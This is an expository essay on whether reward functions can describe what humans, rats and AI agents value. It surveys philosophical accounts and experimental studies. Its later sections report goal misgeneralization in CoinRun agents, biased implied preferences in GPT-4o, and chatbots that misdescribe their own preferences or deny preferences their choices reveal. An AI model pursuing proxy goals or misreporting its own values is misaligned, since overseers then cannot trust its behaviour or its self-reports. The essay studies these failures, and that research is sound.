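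The same could happen with novels. A child whose mother reads to her every night might become attached to stories and, by adulthood, find them rewarding in themselves. This view comes closest to what the sentence ordinarily means, since novels are rewarding to her even if no one is born loving them. Sotala describes a similar process, in which people form concepts that group together situations where they received rewards, and come to value those concepts for their own sake, though he ties the result to the brain's value function.

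If the Lions had value for the fan only because he had learned that they predicted afternoons with his father, his interest should fade some time after his father dies, whereas it should survive if he has become attached to the team. Many fans' interest does survive, but a nativist could reply that the team still predicts other pleasures.

The account also avoids the circle about goals, because attachment isn't a matter of learning which goals bring the most reward. Sripada argues that no one can learn a new reward function in that way. Suppose an agent's reward function favours cheese over grapes. It may pick grapes by accident or through ignorance, but otherwise it will always pick cheese. Nothing it learns about the consequences of its choices can reverse this, since the reward function defines success in that learning. A higher-order reward function that selected the first would itself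 be fixed. Sripada concludes that such agents are not truly responsible for what they do, and that whether humans are such agents is an open empirical question.

The attachment process remains vague. Sripada says a standard statistical technique, which infers hidden causes from observations, gives a decent first approximation. But the fan's boyhood afternoons contained a team, a stadium, a sport and his father, and something has to determine why he became attached to the Lions and not to Sunday afternoons. An observer trying to infer a reward function from behaviour faces much the same question.

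### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx thinks the trouble starts with the assumption that one thing must both drive learning and be the goal. On his view, evidentialism, reward signals are evidence about another quantity, which he calls basic value, and the mind tries to estimate and maximise that quantity. Value in the technical sense is the long-term expectation of basic value.

He compares this to sight. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses the signal to estimate how far away the tree is. The estimate is about the tree's distance, not about the retina. Likewise, a good novel produces a reward signal, and the brain uses that signal to estimate how good reading novels is.

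In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of each step. The agent never observes θ, but it updates its beliefs about θ from each reward signal. De Font-Reaulx shows that, in simple environments, temporal-difference learning arrives at the right values without calculating these updates explicitly, as long as the signal is correct on average. If a novel has a basic value of 10 and the signals are 7, 12 and 11, more reading will bring the estimate close to 10. But if cliffhangers always add 5 to the signal, the estimate will settle at 15, and more reading won't correct it. His own example is a person for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

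Evidentialism explains why people don't want to spend their lives pressing a button. A signal from a button is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion, and someone who knows its source can disregard it. Evidentialism also explains how facts can change what we want without any new reward. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, before she has taken a bite.

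On this view, "I enjoy good novels" is closest to a report of the evidence, and "I value good novels" is closest to a report of the estimate. The dutiful reader has a high estimate despite poor evidence, while the snob refuses to accept the excellent evidence about her romance. Even the reading of "I enjoy good novels" needs care, because de Font-Reaulx argues in *The Pursuit of Value* that identifying pleasant experience with reward signals is empirically implausible.

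De Font-Reaulx says basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and that it need not correspond to anything in the world. He imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does by his estimates of holiness, even if nothing is holy. This is a good answer to the objection that evidentialism requires objective values, but it makes it hard to say when a signal is misleading. If there is no holiness, there is no true amount of it for Kurt's estimates to approach, and the proof that learning leads to the right values doesn't apply to him. The mind also needs some initial link between signals and basic value. If evolution supplied that link, part of what nativists said about the reward function may be true of the link.

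### Which signals are mistakes?

John Wentworth and David Lorell reached a similar view by noticing how people talk. Someone may say that she thought she wanted a certain career but found it dull once she tried it, or that she spent years pursuing a goal that was never really her own. Such people seem to have beliefs about their values and to revise them. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is the data from which people learn about their values.

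Their main example is escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. Suppose a woman enjoys them and then feels disgusted when she hears what they are. But she knows she has a built-in aversion to insects in her mouth. That aversion would have produced disgust whatever her values were, so she decides her disgust is weak evidence of how much she values escamoles.

Statisticians call this "explaining away", and Lorell illustrates it with a wet sidewalk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it rained last night and an independent 40% chance that the sprinklers came on, and that either would have wet the sidewalk. The chance that the sidewalk is wet is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, so if you find it wet, the probability of rain rises to 0.3/0.58, or about 52%. If you then learn that the sprinklers were on, the probability of rain falls back to 30%. Similarly, a reader who abandons a novel while she has flu may reasonably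 blame the flu and try the book again.

It is hard to know which causes count as interference. The snob may attribute her pleasure in the romance to crude tricks that work on everyone, and conclude that it isn't evidence of what she values. A friend may reply that she obviously likes romances and should admit it. They still agree about every signal in her brain and its cause. Even whether the flu interferes is open to dispute, because we could say that the reader values novels and the illness distorted the signal, or that what she values is reading novels while she is well.

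Defenders of the proposal reply that some uncertainty of this kind is normal in science. The temperature of a gas is a useful quantity, although even a complete list of the particles' speeds would leave a little doubt about its exact value. But with enough particles, people who start from very different assumptions will agree on the temperature almost exactly. More data about the snob's pleasure might not bring her and her friend any closer to agreement, because they disagree about what the data are evidence of.

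Some critics also doubt that there are real values to discover. A woman who is embarrassed at 30 by the ideals she had at 15 may have been wrong about her values then, or her values may have changed. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that people reason as though they had real values to learn about. Lorell leaves open what, if anything, those values are.

### Values without scores

On all these accounts, a mind's values lie in something that scores outcomes. Aronowitz argues that this leaves out how a mind divides up the possibilities before scoring them. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer believes in keeping meat and dairy apart, and neither her feelings nor her conscious thoughts favour the old rules. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she might choose a different lunch if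 she asked instead whether she wanted spicy food. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values aspects of her former life.

For some agents, the divisions would add nothing. Suppose an engineer builds three robots to work in hedge mazes. One trims the hedges, one finds the way out and one clears obstacles. The trimmer needs to represent the height of the hedges, while the navigator needs only a floor plan. We could guess each robot's task from its map, but only because the engineer chose the map to suit the task the robot is rewarded for.

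Human divisions have other sources. In one study, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs of motion. It would also take people a lot of effort to reorganise their memories every time their values changed, so old divisions tend to persist. Aronowitz infers that the divisions contain information about our values that our current rewards lack, and that they are part of what it is to value something.

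She is right that rewards alone don't determine what a person does. It is less clear that the divisions are values. The French speakers' habit may affect how they plan a walk, but nobody would say they value turning corners. Masha's question about lunch may similarly be left over from something she used to value.

Still, the idea helps with the snob. Suppose she sorts books into literature and trash as soon as she sees them, and only asks herself which work of literature she would like best. Something in her brain might give romances a score of 8, so that "I enjoy romances" is true of her on the realist reading. But that score would never affect what she buys, because she doesn't consider romances. A friend with the same scores who sorted books by length would buy a romance.

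## How well does a reward description predict behaviour in new situations?

Unlike the snob, the bookshop reader weighs all her options, but even her reward function can fail to determine what she will do when something changes. Suppose somebody delivers a good novel to her home one evening. She has time for one book and no longer has to go out to get it. Will she still go to the shop?

If reading a good novel is worth 10 wherever she does it, she stays in, because the trip is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9. If visiting the shop is worth 9 and reading is worth 0, she leaves the parcel in the hall and goes out. Both reward functions fit her behaviour on every evening before the delivery, so her response to the parcel looks like a good way to choose between them.

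But one of the shaped reward functions, which gives 4.5 for going to the shop and 5 for reading the novel there, allows either prediction. The 5 is the original reward of 10 minus the shop's potential of 5. Her home has a potential of 0, so by the same formula reading at home earns 10, and she stays in. An observer who didn't know where the 5 came from would probably assume that reading at home also earns 5 and predict that she goes out, since the trip is still worth 9.

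The same goes for the reader who seems to enjoy only bookshops. Her scores come from giving the shop a potential of 10, and the formula again gives 10 for reading at home. So the rival accounts differ about the parcel only if we attach the scores to activities, such as reading, rather than to particular moves between states. People normally do this when they hear "I enjoy good novels", but her past evenings don't show that they are right to, because she has only ever read in the shop and may like its armchairs.

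Her behaviour also depends on her beliefs and how she makes decisions. If she thinks the parcel contains a cookbook, she will go out however much she enjoys novels. Someone with a routine like Beth's that doesn't cover parcels would step over the novel on her way to the shop. To predict what the reader will do, we therefore need the reward function, a rule for extending it to new cases, her beliefs and a planner.

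### Rats that work for food they don't want

Psychologists have been running a similar test on rats since the early 1980s. Instead of moving the reward, they spoil it.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while a different kind arrived whatever the rats did. They then paired one of the foods with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill, until the rats refused to eat it. When they gave the rats the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, so the rats couldn't learn by trial and error that it now led to something nasty. Their new dislike of the food could affect their pressing only if they combined it with what they knew about the lever. The rats did combine the two, since those that had learned to dislike the food from the lever pressed less than those that had learned to dislike the free food.

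Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets before the illness again pressed the lever less afterwards. Rats that had earned 500 also refused the pellets, but they pressed about as much as rats that had never been ill.

Suppose we describe these rats with a reward of 10 for eating a pellet, and change it to −10 after the illness. If we assume the rats plan, we predict they will stop pressing the lever, which is roughly right after 100 pellets and wrong after 500. We could give the reward of 10 to pressing instead, but then we get the first group wrong. The natural explanation is that both groups had the same tastes, but with longer training the rats went from pressing because they expected food they liked to pressing out of habit.

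It is less clear how far this applies to people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had volunteers press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days of training kept pressing as before. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer training did not produce such habits. People do have habits, and a few days of pressing buttons may be too little to create one. Still, we can't assume that someone who has gone to the same shop for a month no longer thinks about why she goes.

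### Rats that seek what they had learned to avoid

In another experiment, by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013), rats adjusted faster than a simple learning theory would predict. A lever slid out of the wall, and then a device squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The lever was only a signal, and pressing it did nothing. The rats soon learned to keep away from it, although they eagerly approached another lever that signalled sugar.

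The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies react as if they badly needed salt, a state the rats had never been in. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever, even though they had not tasted the salt since the need began.

Basic temporal-difference learning can't explain this. Suppose the salty water had a reward of −10, so the lever acquired a value of −9. The new need for salt might raise the reward to 10, but the rat would learn this only by tasting the water. Until then, the lever's stored value would stay at −9 and the rat would keep away. A rat that remembered what the lever signalled, and judged the salty water by its current needs, would approach the lever at once.

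A reward function can describe these rats if it includes the state of the body, with −10 for salt when the body has enough and 10 when it has too little. But an observer who had seen only well-fed rats would have had no evidence for the value of 10. She could have predicted the result only if she already knew from physiology that mammals have an appetite for salt when they need it.

### The coin at the end of the level

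The same question arises for artificial agents, where the engineer has the advantage of knowing the training reward exactly. In the best-known early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues in effect built the maze with the red doors that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined.

Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The levels varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

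The reward descriptions "10 for the coin" and "10 for reaching the right-hand end" fit the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity. The agent's behaviour in new levels depends on which pattern is easier for its network to learn. In a maze game, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

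Agents were far more likely to go for the coin in new levels when it had been placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. An observer would likewise learn more from a few evenings with parcels than from years of ordinary evenings.

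Results like these are easy to misread because an agent that runs past a coin sometimes hits it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The same paper describes a different algorithm that did learn to go for the coin. It kept learning in the new levels but received no information about reward there.

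Looking inside the original agent would not have given a clear answer either. It had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated the value of each situation. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a coin on the screen made no noticeable difference to them. To test whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall or just to go right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far. Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's values would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

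In a third game, an agent learned to treat a means as an end. It earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

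In all these cases a reward function describes the new behaviour quite well, but it isn't the training reward. This distinguishes these cases from incompetence, and Langosco and colleagues suggest a way to measure the difference. They compare how probable the behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, they tested an agent that walked to where its goal used to be, and calculated a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing some reward. The probability was about 7% for another agent, which had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The method requires a list of possible rewards with a starting probability for each, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

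CoinRun is now an old experiment with small networks, but its result is what Turner's argument about training reward would lead us to expect.

### Recovering a language model's training reward

Researchers have also tried to fit reward functions to language models. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a reward for avoiding toxic language. They then tried to recover this known reward from the models' outputs. Their algorithm searched for a function that scored harmless text from the trained model higher than toxic text from the original model, by as wide a margin as possible.

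The recovered functions correctly classified about 84% of test sentences for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one, though the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%". Training the original small model with one of these functions as the reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the reward the researchers had written. With the larger model, neither reward made much difference.

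The experiment also showed the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had described. The algorithm produced 60 reward functions in one run, and eight of them did about equally well on the test sentences but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this as a strength because an engineer can pick whichever function suits her purpose, but it is a weakness for someone who wants to know what the model values.

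The success is also limited. The researchers knew that the training had targeted toxicity and chose their examples accordingly. Someone who didn't know this would first have had to guess what to compare. The recovered functions slightly outperformed the original reward at spotting toxic sentences, so they can't have been exact copies of it. They may capture the general idea of toxicity, which is easy to find in text, without the peculiarities of the original reward. When the reinforcement learning had gone badly, the function recovered from the smaller model did no better than chance.

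### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had deliberately trained. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They then tried to find a utility function that would reproduce the answers.

Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

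P(x over y) = F[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. If the parrot has a mean of 1.5, a good novel has a mean of 0.5 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time.

This worked better in larger models. One test was to look for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a novel, a novel to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. If a model picked at random and then stuck to its picks, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The researchers could also estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity with a simple linear formula, again more accurately in larger models. That is some evidence for an internal reward, although a network can contain information that it doesn't use to choose.

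Larger models also valued means to an end roughly as a value function would. The researchers described situations that could lead to good or bad outcomes with various probabilities, and compared the models' utilities for the situations with the values implied by the outcomes and their probabilities. The match improved with model size and disappeared when the stated probabilities were unrealistic.

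Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems, some of them disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But they fitted the models' utilities to "A" or "B" answers about hypothetical outcomes, and they say that they mainly measured stated preferences.

The researchers made one attempt to test something closer to ordinary decisions. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether its answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option a little over 60% of the time. That is a fair result with many paintings to choose from, but the fitted utilities still failed to predict well over a third of the answers when only the question format had changed.

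### Noise or more than one ranking?

Several critics doubt that a model has one set of preferences to find. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) examines how the preferences a model expresses change with the setting in which people use it. It notes that the results of earlier questionnaires shifted with the prompt's language, the question order and the answer format. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) criticises most tests of moral preferences for using a single phrasing, and finds that the answers are inconsistent in important ways when researchers try several.

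Mazeika and colleagues partly allowed for the effect of option order by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the answers. But if a model always picks whichever option comes first, this procedure records a 50% preference for each, as it would for an indifferent model. The rule about position then appears in the fitted utilities as noise in the model's preferences.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether this inconsistency is noise. Suppose a model picks the parrot over the novel 80% of the time and the novel over the bicycle 70% of the time. If it has a single ranking, with the same kind of noise around every outcome, it should pick the parrot over the bicycle at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, the single ranking doesn't fit, even though the parrot still wins and there is no cycle. The study found significant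 violations of this rule in every model and dataset it tested.

A model's preferences can therefore contain few cycles and still fit a single ranking poorly. This result doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their formula lets some outcomes be noisier than others, and unequal noise can produce the same pattern. If the parrot's utility varies a lot and the other two hardly vary, the parrot may win only 60% of its comparisons against an option that the novel nearly always beats. The more interesting explanation, given in the study's title, is that a model may switch between several rankings, in which case their average might describe none of its choices very well.

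A related problem arises when people use a model to estimate someone else's tastes, for instance by asking how much a customer would pay for a hotel room. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Their finding concerns a model's estimates of another person's preferences, not the model's own, but an assistant might use such estimates to buy our reader a book.

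### Offering a model what it prefers

If someone prefers novels to television, we expect her to do more than pick novels from a list. She might also finish her work early if a novel is waiting for her. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tests whether language models behave similarly.

The researchers first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to the stated preferences of seven models. The outcomes concerned policies and saving people or animals, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others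 low. Other language models, which couldn't see the promised outcomes, judged which entry was better.

The table shows how often the judges preferred the entry written under the first condition, leaving out ties.

| Conditions compared | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome, against one ranked low | 51% |
| An appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 77% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "You are a skilled essayist" | 61% |
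| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 41% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, so they weren't already doing their best. But the prospect of an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference to their writing, even when the gap in utility was wider or the outcome was saving 1,000 lives. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. A person who thought the prize was fictional wouldn't work harder for it, however much she wanted it. The last row of the table shows that the models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, which weakens this explanation. But training discourages them from helping with anything harmful, so they may have reacted to the harmful words without believing in the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also couldn't afford to test the most advanced models,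 and they accept that goals might show up in other situations. They found that a utility function can predict one kind of answer almost perfectly without predicting effort at all.

### Adding a planner

Some researchers now fit a planner together with the reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed a model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks a speaker how it tasted. The speaker can choose among eight descriptions, some blunt and some evasive, such as "not amazing". The model gives separate weights to how informative she is, how kind she is and how she comes across, and assumes that she thinks about how the listener will interpret her words.

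Murthy and colleagues fitted these weights to several commercial chatbots. The weights predicted answers left out of the fitting with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are easy to beat, and the left-out answers came from the same kinds of scenario as those used in the fitting. The weights also changed as expected when a prompt told the chatbot to be informative or to be kind, and they changed more than people's do under similar instructions. So the weights describe a chatbot under a particular instruction, and predicting its behaviour under another requires knowing how instructions change them.

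*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) sets a harder test, in which a description fitted in one game has to predict play in another. The researchers used three games that set a player's own interest against that of a group. In one, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. The researchers gave the models 24 personas and fitted a utility function with terms for the player's own payoff, the payoffs of others, inequality and the environment.

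In such games an action can have many explanations. A player may contribute because she cares about the others, because she expects them to repay her or because she has misjudged them. A player who looks selfish may only have failed to think ahead. So the researchers also fitted a planner, with a discount factor, a probability of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the previous move and a rate of random errors. The method also includes a belief about how the other player would behave, which the researchers had to assume.

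This worked better than assuming that the models planned perfectly. A description fitted to choices in one game also partly predicted choices in the others. Abels and colleagues inferred other preferences from standard economic questionnaires, which measure things like concern for others outside any game, but these didn't consistently predict play. A questionnaire may show that a model cares about the environment without showing what the model will do when protecting the environment costs it money.

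The result is encouraging for the descriptive reading, because part of the fitted description carried over to a new situation. But the three games resemble each other, and the researchers chose the four terms of the utility function in advance so that all the games could share them. In doing so, they assumed that a payoff in one game was the same sort of thing as a payoff in another, much as we assumed that reading at home is the same as reading in the shop.

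### What a chatbot says it likes

It would be simpler to ask a model how it would behave, if its answers were accurate. In December 2025 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini could describe how they would answer questions, and he reported the results in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer* (2025). He asked each chatbot to name its favourite animal ten times, each time in a new conversation. The answer was the octopus in 37 of the 40 conversations.

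He then started new conversations by asking for the chatbot's second-favourite animal. In 11 of 12 cases, it again named the octopus. When he then asked for its favourite, it usually named a crow or a raven. In ten of these conversations, he asked whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite first, and every time it said no or probably not. ChatGPT and Grok put the chance of naming the octopus at or near 0%, though both had named it in all ten of the earlier conversations.

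These are small, informal tests, and Schwitzgebel says he wasn't trying to find out whether chatbots really have favourites. Another tester tried 22 models and also found that the octopus was the most common answer, but it came up only 37% of the time. Still, the chatbots were badly wrong about what they would have said, and an observer who had counted earlier answers would have done much better.

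David Chalmers has suggested that the thing we talk to in such cases may be the individual conversation. If so, asking for a second favourite first might create a speaker who really does like crows best. Schwitzgebel replies that this doesn't make the answers accurate. If the question created the speaker, it should have said that a different question would have produced a different speaker, and if the speaker already existed, it was wrong about itself.

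Controlled studies also find gaps between what models say and what they choose. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Gu and colleagues (2025) compared the two directly and found that they often diverged, and Shen and colleagues (2025) found mismatches between the values models state and the actions they choose. For example, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people over another's when asked outright, although its answers to many separate comparisons imply that it does.

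A model's statements about its preferences predict some of its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did a task. If a chatbot keeps saying that it enjoys good novels, we might expect it to choose novels from a list and recommend them to us. We have much less reason to expect it to write a better essay because we promised it a novel.
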